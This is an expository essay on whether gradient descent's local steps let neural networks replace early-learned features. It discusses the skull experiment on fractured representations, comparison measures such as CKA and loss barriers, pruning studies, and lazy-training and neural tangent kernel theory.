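# Local optimisation in gradient descent and whether networks can rebuild the features they learned first

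## What does it mean to say that gradient descent makes only local changes?

Engineers train nearly all artificial neural networks by gradient descent. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Because each change is small and depends on how the errors vary around the current weights, some researchers argue that training can only patch what a network learned first, not replace it with something better.

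The argument depends heavily on the meaning of "local". It can mean that each step uses information only from the current weights, which is true of gradient descent by construction. People also use it to mean that the weights end up near where they began, or that the features a network learned early last until training ends, but neither follows from how a single step works.

Specifying a training run requires an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*). The architecture is usually a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers h from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each result, giving σ(Wh + b). A common σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.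 Each output number belongs to one unit of the layer. The objective is the loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data, where θ is all of its weights together.

A feature is a property of the input, such as a vertical edge or a patch of grass, that a unit or a direction in a layer's activity responds to and that later layers use. A layer's representation is the whole pattern of features it uses to encode its inputs, and a mechanism is the computation that turns particular features into the network's output. Two networks can agree on every training example and still differ in mechanism. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of an image classifier that could identify an object by its shape or by its background. Objects and backgrounds are correlated in most photograph collections, so both methods score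 well until somebody changes the backgrounds.

### The gradient step as a small optimisation problem

The gradient g is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent replaces the weights θ by θ − ηg, where η is a positive number called the step size or learning rate. "Step size" is slightly inaccurate because, as Sutherland points out in *Optimization* (2025), the distance moved is η‖g‖, so the same η produces longer moves where the loss is steep and shorter ones where it is flatter.

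Why this rule? Suppose one wants the best possible change Δ to the weights. Mapping the whole loss function is out of the question with so many weights, but close to θ the loss is nearly a sloping plane, L(θ) + g·Δ. Minimising the plane by itself gives nonsense, because a plane falls forever in one direction. The remedy is to charge for distance:

J(Δ) = L(θ) + g·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2η)

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives g + Δ/η = 0, so Δ = −ηg, which is the gradient step. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) starts from this derivation. Sutherland glosses the distance term as "don't go too far". A smaller η penalises distance more heavily.

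Distance can be measured in different ways, and different measures lead to different optimisers. *MuonIO* (2026) derives ordinary gradient descent from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Muon, a newer optimiser, comes from the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

No term in J refers to features or to the loss outside the neighbourhood of θ. Sutherland illustrates the consequence with a network that has one weight w and output ReLU(wx), trained on a single example in which the input 1 should give the output 1. For positive w the loss is (w − 1)², with a perfect fit at w = 1. For negative w the output is always zero, so the loss is constant at 1 and its slope is zero. A run that starts at w = −1 therefore stays there.

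Vastola and colleagues call the one-step view "myopic" for this sort of reason. For a loss curve with two valleys, they computed the sequence of moves that is best over the whole path. That path first climbs out of the shallow valley, which raises the loss, and ends in the deep one. Nothing in J would lead a rule built from it to make that climb.

The plane approximates the loss well only where the loss curves little. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Sutherland proves that if the curvature stays below 2/η along a step, the step lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. This guarantee therefore depends on the steps being small enough. If the curvature exceeds 2/η, a step can overshoot and raise the loss.

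Working optimisers add some machinery to the basic rule:

- Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from a random handful of examples, a minibatch, which makes steps cheap and their direction noisy.
- Momentum follows a weighted combination of the current gradient and past ones, which carries the weights across flat stretches.
- Adam, a very widely used optimiser, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, which evens out the speed at which different weights move.
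- Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) derives Adam's update as steepest descent under a measure of distance that changes from step to step, so Adam still fits the local picture. Momentum and Adam also use gradients from points the run has already visited, so it is not quite true that they use information only from the current point, but neither uses the loss at weights the run has yet to reach.

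### How far small steps can travel

Many small steps can add up to a large change. A thousand steps of length 0.01 cover a distance of 10 if they all point the same way, but almost no distance if they cancel out. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that developers sometimes train language models for more than a million steps.

Weight decay shrinks the starting weights' contribution to the current weights. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives the update for AdamW (Adam with weight decay), in which each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ before adding the new update. Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, typically 0.1 for language models. With λ at 0.1 and η held at 0.0003, the starting weights lose about two thirds of their remaining contribution every 33,000 steps. After a million steps, their coefficient is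 below one part in a trillion. Real runs lower η during training, which slows this decay, but the starting weights can still almost vanish from the sum.

The start may still influence the network after the starting weights are gone. The updates that replaced those weights were gradients computed at weights that still carried the early features, so they may have repeatedly restored the same features. How far the weights have moved therefore doesn't determine whether early features survive, since they can persist through a large change in the weights or disappear after a small one.

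In lazy training the weights and the features both barely change, so the two senses of "local" agree. But a small movement of the weights can also change a layer's output greatly. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, observe that the gradient update from a single example acts only along the direction of that example's input to the layer. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, with random starting weights scaled to roughly preserve the length of the input, the weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 32. A one-direction update with a norm of 1 moves the weights by only about 3 per cent of their own length, yet it changes the layer's response to that input, before the nonlinearity, by an amount as large as the response itself.

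Two networks can also be far apart in weight space and still compute the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming weights and biases, doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. More generally, the output stays the same when the layer's weights W become PW, its biases b become Pb, and the next layer's weights V become VPᵀ, where P is any permutation matrix. The features are only reordered, though the weights may be far from where they were.

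*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) traces the study of this permutation symmetry back to 1990. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa count about 10^55109 such rearrangements for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. With so many equivalent arrangements, the distance between two sets of weights is poor evidence of whether a network has kept its features.

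### Overwriting and rebuilding

If an early feature disappears, it may have been overwritten, meaning that new training changed the weights that carried it and the feature was lost. Or the network may have rebuilt it, meaning that the network now does the same job with different features or a different mechanism. The complaint against gradient descent concerns rebuilding, so examples of overwriting are not evidence against it.

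Overwriting is comparatively easy to demonstrate, since one need only measure an ability, train on something else, and measure again. Bordt and colleagues slipped benchmark questions into the training text of a 124-million-parameter language model, repeating some of them 144 times, and then carried on with clean text. The model's advantage on those questions over unseen ones eventually disappeared. They also gave OLMo-7B, a larger open model, four exposures to benchmark questions, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. Resuming ordinary training for 13 per cent of the remaining schedule removed 87 per cent of that gain. (When new learning damages performance on whole earlier tasks, researchers speak of catastrophic forgetting.)

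These runs show that gradient descent can erase what a model has memorised. They contain no sign of a better-organised replacement, but they were not designed to find one. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show where the loss occurred, because a feature can persist in an early layer after later layers have stopped using it. Showing that the feature itself has gone requires examining the network's internal activity, for instance by training a new output layer on the early layer's activity and checking whether the information is still there.

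A network has rebuilt the features behind an ability only if it can do the same task before and after the change, uses different features to do it, and no longer relies on the old ones. A classifier that learns to detect shapes but still uses backgrounds has gained a feature without replacing one. Changed activity is too weak a test. Simon and colleagues report general agreement that feature learning requires, at a minimum, that hidden activity on a given input change from its initial values, but a layer could meet that minimum by doubling all its outputs.

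### Comparing two networks

Since raw weights mislead, researchers compare networks, or one network at two moments, by other means. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. One feeds the same inputs to both networks and records a layer's activity in each as a table, X and Y, with a row per input and a column per unit, shifted so that every column averages zero. CKA makes no attempt to match units. It compares which pairs of inputs each layer treats as alike:

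CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

with Frobenius norms throughout. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of pairwise similarities. Reordering the units, rotating the activity or scaling all of it up leaves the score alone, which takes care of permutation symmetry. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately stopped short of ignoring every invertible linear change. They prove that a measure which did so could not tell two full-rank representations apart once a layer had as many units as there were inputs.

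CKA scores are harder to interpret. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from random starting weights and found CKA below 0.05 at every layer they compared, though both networks were accurate. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) says that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes work that changed CKA to values chosen in advance with almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. A drop in CKA during training is therefore a reason to suspect that a network has rebuilt its features, but it is far from enough to show it. A high score doesn't rule out rebuilding either, because the largest directions of variation dominate the calculation, and a small but important feature could change with little effect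 on the score.

Another instrument is the barrier. One draws a straight line between two sets of trained weights, θA and θB, evaluates the loss along it, and records the worst excess over the average of the two ends. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the standard definition, for networks with about equal loss:

B(θA, θB) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θA + λθB) − ½[L(θA) + L(θB)]

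When B is near zero, researchers commonly say that the two networks lie in the same basin. Neyshabur and colleagues note that people use the word loosely, and they formally define a basin as a convex region where the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises. In practice, the word means a region where a straight line can join any two points without a marked rise in loss. Two solutions with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path of low loss.

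A barrier also doesn't prove that two networks work differently. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w and then by v, and should return 1 when its input is 1, so that the loss is (vw − 1)². The settings v = 10, w = 0.1 and v = 0.1, w = 10 compute the same function with zero loss. Halfway between them, both weights are 5.05, the output is about 25.5, and the loss is about 600. More extreme pairs of settings make the loss at the midpoint arbitrarily large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of multi-layer networks.

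As a precaution, researchers usually reorder the units of one network to match the other before drawing the line. After reordering, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between separately trained wide image classifiers. But Kiss and colleagues report that barriers between narrow networks stay large even after reordering, and Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found low barriers between language models only after also allowing for other symmetries, such as rotations. Ainsworth and colleagues also prove that finding the best reordering is computationally intractable in general, so a remaining barrier may reflect a poor match.

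The absence of a loss barrier is also ambiguous, because two networks with different features can evidently lie in the same basin. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of very wide, separately trained networks without reordering their neurons, and lost only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. The loss barrier also came close to zero once they rescaled the averaged network's confidence. Their measurements suggest that this works because each layer of the averaged network produces roughly a scaled-down sum of what the two originals produce, so the average behaves like an ensemble of both.

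The most direct evidence about a network's mechanism comes from changing one attribute of the input and measuring the loss. Lubana and colleagues call a network invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute does not raise the loss, and they call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. They created an attribute they could control by pasting a small box into photographs, at a position that indicated the correct label. They tested the networks on images with the box removed, with the box moved to a random position, and with the box kept in position but the photograph replaced by a random one. Networks trained with the box did much worse when its position was random, while networks trained without it did as well as before.

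Running such a test before and after further training gives direct evidence about whether the network has rebuilt its features. If accuracy holds up and moving the box no longer lowers it, the network has stopped depending on the box and does the task some other way. However, the test only detects changes in which input attributes the network uses. A network that completely reorganised how it detects shapes internally, but still classified by shape, would get the same trials right and wrong as before.

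## Why might a network be unable to reorganise what it learned first?

A network could reorganise its features without changing its outputs, so we can only tell whether training does this by inspecting the units themselves. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks simple enough to draw each unit's whole behaviour as a picture. Those pictures led them to the strongest version of the complaint about gradient descent, that a network may never be able to build in a regularity it missed early in training.

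The problem has been called fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured when separate pieces of the network each handle the same concept, and entangled when those pieces also disturb functions that ought to be independent of it. A model that counted bricks with one set of units and apples with another would have a fractured representation of counting. If the kind of object also distorted the count, the representation would be entangled as well. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network handles each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts apart. According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks trained towards a specific objective tend to develop fractured and entangled representations, and good performance can hide this.

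### The skull experiment

Each network in the experiment draws a single image. It takes a pixel's coordinates x and y, the pixel's distance from the centre, and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the image, which is therefore a complete record of what the network does on that grid. Recording a hidden unit's activity at every pixel, with low values coloured red and high values blue, similarly produces a map that shows everything the unit responds to.

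Researchers call these compositional pattern-producing networks. Their units apply a mixture of functions, including sines and bell-shaped Gaussian curves, whereas an ordinary network might use ReLU throughout. This mixture makes some regularities easy to produce. For example, a Gaussian unit whose only input is x gives the same value at x and −x, so its map is mirror-symmetric. Any later unit that depends on x only through this one also has a symmetric map.

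The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked, and received a new batch descended from them. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced each batch by randomly altering the weights of the networks that generated the chosen images, adding units and connections, and sometimes combining two parent networks. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from. Nobody set a target, and the skull's early ancestors looked nothing like a skull.

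Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained on the same skull image by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would be organised like the bred one. SGD usually uses a minibatch for each step, but in these runs every step used every pixel, so there was no minibatch noise. The first obstacle was the bred network's irregular wiring. When they gave that network random weights and trained it, all three attempts got stuck on poor copies of the skull.

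They therefore converted the bred network into an ordinary layered one. The conversion places each unit in a layer after the units it depends on. Where a connection skips layers, it adds units that pass the value along unchanged. The layered network computes exactly what the bred one did, so the bred skull is one setting of the layered network's weights. This means a well-organised solution exists in the space that SGD searches. That solution has zero loss because its own output is the target.

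Finally, Kumar and colleagues gave the layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. The copy looks the same as the original, but the hidden units look very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some units trace the outline of the skull, and others pick out the eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct maps, and the remaining units repeat earlier ones. In the SGD network, they found no sign of the symmetry in any of the 12 layers below the output. Its maps are mostly irregular, finely detailed patchworks that look little like a skull.

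They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink, and the image remains recognisably a skull throughout. Varying a weight in the SGD network distorts the image in ways with no obvious meaning and usually breaks the symmetry. The researchers picked the published examples to show each network in its best light, but they also released the complete set.

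A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the bred apple, changing a single weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit, while in the SGD apple, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU units only, in case the peculiar mixture of activation functions explained the result. Those maps contain recognisable skull shapes, overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancel out by the output. The SGD network might also hold tidy features along directions of a layer's activity rather than in single units, so they redrew each layer along its directions of greatest variation. This made the maps slightly more orderly but nothing like those of the bred network. They also shifted whole columns of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on which directions one treats as the features, and saw the same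 contrast as before.

These checks make it hard to attribute the difference to how the results are presented. Still, the evidence comes from visual inspection of networks for three images, and the bred networks are notable successes among the thousands that Picbreeder's users found. The comparison shows that two networks with the same output can differ enormously inside, but it is harder to judge from it how often SGD would produce something in between.

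### The argument from learning order

The bred skull's ancestry helps explain why the two skulls turned out so differently. Kumar and colleagues traced it and found that symmetry first appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before the skull did. A face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth also came before the skull. Later networks in the line were modified copies of earlier ones, so they inherited the symmetric units and built on them. A change to the mouth made downstream of a symmetric unit affects both sides at once.

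The SGD network's successive images, by contrast, grow directly into the skull, without a stage at which the network has learned symmetry and little else. Each step reduces the pixel error, and a change that improves the left side of the face does this whether or not it improves the right, so the network ends up learning two similar halves separately. To unify them afterwards, it would have to reconcile two working mechanisms, which Kumar and colleagues call "much less straightforward and probably expensive", if it is possible at all. They add that fracture may at some point become too widespread to undo.

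They suspect that the same thing happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus during the same period. The model needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned a general arithmetic skill, so it may develop a separate set of arithmetic shortcuts for calculus. Later improvements to those shortcuts would then not improve its arithmetic in physics.

The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about skulls. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times it was asked, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong all three times. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they acknowledge that its answers alone can't show whether it had unified its counting or used separate mechanisms to cover more kinds of object.

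Newer evidence is mixed. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the skull paper with two of the same authors, notes that researchers have found strikingly regular internal structures in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. It also cites a test in which GPT-5's instruction-following fell by 18.3 per cent when the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. The paper suggests that models may form unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little. That would reconcile the findings, but sensitivity to wording could have other causes, so it is weak evidence about internal organisation.

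Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent as such. They use "conventional SGD" to mean SGD applied to a fixed architecture with a single target, and they allow that other uses of SGD, such as a search for novelty, might do better. They also expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured networks when they pursue a fixed target. They cite a 2011 study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, in which NEAT had to reproduce existing Picbreeder images without human guidance. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Extra size only suggests fracture, but if these networks are fractured, then small gradient steps are not the main cause, because random mutation, which uses no gradient, leads to the same problem when the goal is fixed in advance.

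More data might also help. Kumar and colleagues imagine training one network on two skulls, then eight, then trillions, and allow that at some point it might start to treat skulls as symmetric. They suggest that grokking, a delayed switch from memorised answers to a general rule, might undo fracture, though they doubt that it happens reliably. They also note that people can reorganise what they know by thinking it over, without new information. Further training can change a language model's representation, they say, but language models have no clear analogue of this deliberate revision.

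The order of learning is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The bred network also started small and grew, people with a taste for symmetry chose its ancestors, and it had no target. Any of these might explain its tidiness. A cleaner test would train one layered network by gradient descent on images from the skull's actual ancestry, first the early symmetric shape, then the face, then the skull itself, and check whether the symmetry survives in the network's units. Kumar and colleagues say it is not well understood whether SGD could follow such a path to the same result.

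We should also be able to test how much the networks' internal order depends on human taste. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* describes a re-creation of the Picbreeder website in which AI agents that can interpret images choose which ones to breed. If the resulting networks are as orderly inside as the originals, human taste is not essential to that order.

### Fragmentation as the default

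David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, defends a more conditional claim in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*. He proposes the fractured understanding hypothesis, that deep learning systems typically handle a subject with disconnected components that each work locally. He then asks when to expect this to change.

Freeborn starts from the capacity of large networks, which can fit the same data in many ways and can even memorise completely random labels. Many of the possible solutions are therefore patchworks, which fit different regions of the inputs separately. Small steps tend to reach these first, because fitting one region is easier than finding a rule that many regions share. Once a patchwork fits the training data, changing it would lower the loss little or not at all, which is why Freeborn calls patchwork "a stable resting point".

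On this view, unification generally requires sustained pressure towards simpler solutions, for instance from weight decay, and a simple regularity in the subject that the architecture can represent. Freeborn's main example is a small network trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, which eventually replaces memorised sums with one method for all of them. Large language models, for which arithmetic is a minor part of the training text, seem to rely instead on a collection of narrow rules. He presents this as a tendency with exceptions, since some architectures have a built-in symmetry that leaves less room for separate narrow rules.

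Freeborn and Kumar and colleagues locate the difficulty in different places, and a little algebra makes the difference clear. Suppose that training minimises

L(θ) + cR(θ)

where R is larger for less orderly solutions and c sets how much that counts. (For plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to choosing half the sum of the squared weights as R.) At a patchwork that fits the data perfectly, the gradient of L is zero. With c also at zero, the weights stay where they are, however much better another solution might be. With c above zero, the next step is −ηc∇R, and the weights begin to move towards a more orderly solution.

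Even with a penalty R that favours a tidier network, small steps may not reorganise it. If tidying the network raises the loss L by more than it reduces the penalty cR, the run will stop where the two gradients cancel, at ∇L = −c∇R, with the network still fractured. Freeborn's account explains why nothing happens when c is zero. The argument from order concerns the harder case, where there is a reason to reorganise but small steps still can't reconcile the halves. An experiment without any pressure to reorganise, like the skull experiment, can't be used to distinguish these cases.

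Freeborn also overstates how stable a patchwork is. He says that without weight decay, the network in his arithmetic example stays in its memorising phase indefinitely. But Sheppard and colleagues trained eight networks on modular division with no weight decay or other added pressure, and all eight eventually generalised. They took a median of about 1.26 million steps, compared with 98,000 for networks with weight decay. This may be partly because the standard loss for choosing among answers penalises any confidence below 100 per cent, so it still has a slope after the network gets every training answer right. Freeborn's argument fits the skull networks better, because their loss, a squared error, can reach zero.

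### Attempts to get unified features from gradient descent

The SGD skulls all started from random weights, and gradient descent did not find the unified solution from there. These results do not show whether it could repair a network that is already fractured. Training the finished skull for longer would hardly help to answer that, because its loss is already close to zero and there is almost no gradient left to move the weights.

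Sheppard and colleagues tried adding the missing pressure towards regular maps. They first trained a butterfly network in the conventional way and, like Kumar and colleagues, got irregular maps. Then they added a second, smaller network, which they call a unified factored organizer. It compresses each hidden unit's map of 65,536 values into two numbers and reconstructs the map from them, with less error when the map is regular. The butterfly network's loss includes this error, so gradient descent favours units with regular maps.

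This could fail if the organizer learned to reconstruct irregular maps, because the pressure would then disappear. Sheppard and colleagues guarded against this by updating the organizer only on the quarter of each map that it already reconstructed best. They also tried a version that compresses the activity of a whole layer at one pixel.

In the successful runs, many more units had symmetric maps or picked out prominent parts of the butterfly. The method did not work for every random start, and both of the networks shown drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the conventional network did. One of them also contained many near-duplicate units, so a network can evidently have regular features without having just one of each. This is a problem for a method meant to produce unified representations, because duplication is part of what fracture means.

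Even so, gradient descent did reach orderly features from a random start in these runs, at least sometimes, once the loss rewarded them. The extra pressure began at step 1,000 of 50,000 and was at full strength by step 5,000, so the network had little time to settle into a fractured solution first. Switching it on after step 50,000 would directly test whether the network can repair fractured features.

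Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), a separate group, came closest to such a test in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They started from a trained, fractured skull network and compared the maps of the units in each layer. Where two units were similar, they deleted one at random. They then trained the remaining network without resetting its weights, and repeated the process. This shrank the network from 5,477 weights to 343. The surviving units had clearer maps, many of them with consistent left-right symmetry. Three standard pruning methods produced nothing comparable when used to shrink the network to similar sizes, so making a network small is not enough by itself.

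It is unclear whether gradient descent rebuilt the features here or pruning uncovered good ones that were already present. Do and colleagues introduced the method suspecting that redundancy might be hiding partly organised features. However, Kumar and colleagues saw no symmetric units below the output of their unpruned skull, which suggests that at least some of the symmetry developed during retraining. But their skull came from a different training run, so following individual units through the pruning and retraining would give a firmer answer.

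The procedure also deleted far more than duplicates. The similarity threshold was one divided by the number of active units in the layer, so with 20 active units, two maps with a cosine similarity of just 0.06 would count as similar enough for one to be deleted. Gradient descent may have done the rebuilding, but only after an outside procedure had destroyed most of the old mechanism. This is some evidence that a fractured network can be a usable starting point for a better one, but it doesn't show that small steps alone could make the change.

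Do and colleagues also scored their networks by altering each weight and having a vision-language model judge the resulting image. Similarity pruning scored above zero on all three Picbreeder images, and the other pruning methods scored zero. I think the maps are stronger evidence than these scores.

In the main text, a weight gets credit when the altered image keeps its identity, but under the printed prompt the judge should answer yes when the image's meaning has changed, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

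The same researchers also explain fracture without appealing to learning order. As layers get wider, they argue, orderly solutions make up a vanishing share of all the weight settings that fit the target, so a random start will usually lead to a solution that isn't orderly. They trained small networks to add up three striped patterns, and the share that found an orderly solution was highest at a width of six units and fell as the networks got wider. Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They conclude that the orderly share approaches one at the ideal size, but their own table gives an upper limit of 0.0026 for a task with three parts.

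Whatever the explanation, the recovery was fragile. Pruning and retraining worked on a skull network with 12 layers, but left the network fractured when it had 11 or 13. The method also failed when Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that more data will unify a network's features, although these three pictures have much less in common than the many skulls that Kumar and colleagues had in mind.

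## When does training provably stay near its starting point?

For some models we can calculate exactly how much of the starting point survives training. A simple case is a linear model with two weights, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), which predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Suppose it has to fit one training example, with input x = (1, 2) and target y = 5, and starts at θ = (3, 0), where its prediction is 3.

With the loss ½(θ·x − y)², the gradient is (θ·x − y)x. The error, θ·x − y, is a single number, so every gradient is a multiple of x and every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). The only point on that path that fits the example is (3.4, 0.8), since 3.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 5. With a step size of 0.1, the error halves at each step and the weights converge to that point.

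Many other weights fit the example equally well, including (1, 2), but gradient descent can't reach them from this start. Each step moves the weights along x, which never changes 2θ₁ − θ₂. That combination equals 6 at both (3, 0) and (3.4, 0.8), but 0 at (1, 2). The solutions form a straight line at right angles to x, so the path along x is also the shortest way to that line. Gradient descent therefore stops at the nearest solution, (3.4, 0.8), which is about 0.89 from the start, while (1, 2) is about 2.83 away.

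The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the inputs.

### Extending the result to networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the available gradient directions change as the weights move. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) proves that a weaker version of the result still holds if those directions don't change too much.

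Let f(θ) be the list of the model's predictions on its training examples, and let E = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ be the size of the error at the starting weights θ₀. The Jacobian J(θ) is a table of slopes, with a row for each example and a column for each weight, that records how each prediction responds to each weight. The theorem requires two things of J everywhere within a distance 4E/α of the start:

- For any list of errors r on the training examples, the gradient Jᵀr is at least α times and at most β times as long as r, where α is above zero.
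- J differs by at most α²/(2β) between any two points in the region.

If the step size η is at most 1/(2β²), the squared error falls geometrically to zero, losing at least a fraction ηα²/2 of its value at each step. Under the same condition, the total length of all the steps is at most 4β/α times the distance from the start to the nearest solution, so the weights never get further than this from the start and take a fairly direct route.

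The factor 4β/α is the ratio of two bounds on distance. Moving the weights by one unit changes the predictions by at most β, so every solution is at least E/β from the start. The proof shows that gradient descent reaches zero error along a path no longer than 4E/α. In the linear example, α and β are both √5 and E is 2, so the lower bound is 2/√5 (about 0.89), and the run moved exactly that far.

A similar result holds for stochastic gradient descent, which with high probability also stays in a small neighbourhood of the start. But "near-minimal" can be a loose description. If β is 100 times α, the theorem allows the run to end 400 times as far from the start as the nearest solution.

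The conditions are also hard to establish for real networks. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem for networks applies only to those with a single hidden layer, when only the weights going into that layer are trained and there are no more training examples than numbers in each input. With that few examples, a linear model could usually fit the data too. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, exceeds the limit, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi acknowledge "a huge gap" between their result and practical use.

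The theorem restricts the weights more tightly than the features. Its second condition lets the Jacobian change by up to half its size, but showing that features stay fixed requires the Jacobian to stay nearly constant.

### Learning without changing the features

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, study when this happens. They compare a network with its linearisation at the starting weights:

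f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in the weights, though not in the input x. In place of x₁ and x₂ it uses the slopes ∇f(x; θ₀), which are computed at the starting weights and stay fixed during training. Every network behaves like its linearisation for the first few steps. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the network stays close to its linearisation until the end. In that case, the network fits the data before its slopes change much.

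For the squared loss, they show that this happens when the following number is far below 1:

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

Here Df contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²f describes how fast those slopes change. So training is lazy if the error is small, the slopes are steep, or the slopes change slowly.

Multiplying the network's output by a large number s makes κ small, as long as the starting error doesn't grow. The slopes and their rate of change both grow by a factor of s, but κ depends on the rate of change divided by the square of the slopes, so it falls as 1/s.

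The two-weight network from the barrier example, which multiplies its input by w and then by v, shows how scaling up the output affects a feature. Both weights start at 1. We subtract the network's starting output, as Chizat and colleagues do in some experiments, and multiply the result by s, so an input of 1 gives an output of s(vw − 1). If the target is 1, small gradient steps fit it perfectly whether s is 1 or 100. With s = 1, both weights grow to √2, and the hidden activity w rises by 41 per cent. With s = 100, both weights grow to √1.01, and the hidden activity rises by only 0.5 per cent.

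The same is true of larger networks. The slope of the output with respect to an output weight is the activity of the hidden unit that the weight connects to the output. If the slopes stay fixed, so does that activity, and training can only change how the network combines the features it started with, which are normally random.

Making a network wider can have the same effect as scaling up its output. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of m hidden units and multiplies the sum by 1/√m, which keeps the output moderate when the contributions are random. To raise the output by 1, the contributions have to rise by √m in total, or by 1/√m each if they all rise equally. With 10,000 units, each has to rise by only 0.01. If the network multiplies the sum by 1/m instead, each contribution has to rise by 1, however many units there are.

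Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe what happens in the limit of infinite width. The neural tangent kernel of a network with a single output is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where the gradients are again slopes with respect to the weights. If the network takes a small step on the example x′, where its error is e, its output at x changes by about −ηeK(x, x′). The kernel therefore tells us how learning about one input affects the answer to another. In the linear example, the kernel of the input with itself is 1² + 2² = 5, which is why each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η.

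Jacot and colleagues prove that, with the 1/√m scaling in every hidden layer, the kernel approaches a fixed function as the layers widen. That function depends on the network's depth, nonlinearity and the variance of its starting weights, but not on the labels, and it stays constant during training. For the squared loss, the network's outputs then follow a linear equation that can be solved exactly.

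There is some dispute about whether this means no features change. Jacot and colleagues note that each unit changes less as width grows, but the units' combined change still matters to the output. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue from this that such networks do learn features, through small changes spread across a whole layer. They trained networks with two hidden layers on text, and the total change in the last hidden layer rose from 4.9 at a width of 10,000 to 10.6 at a width of 30,000.

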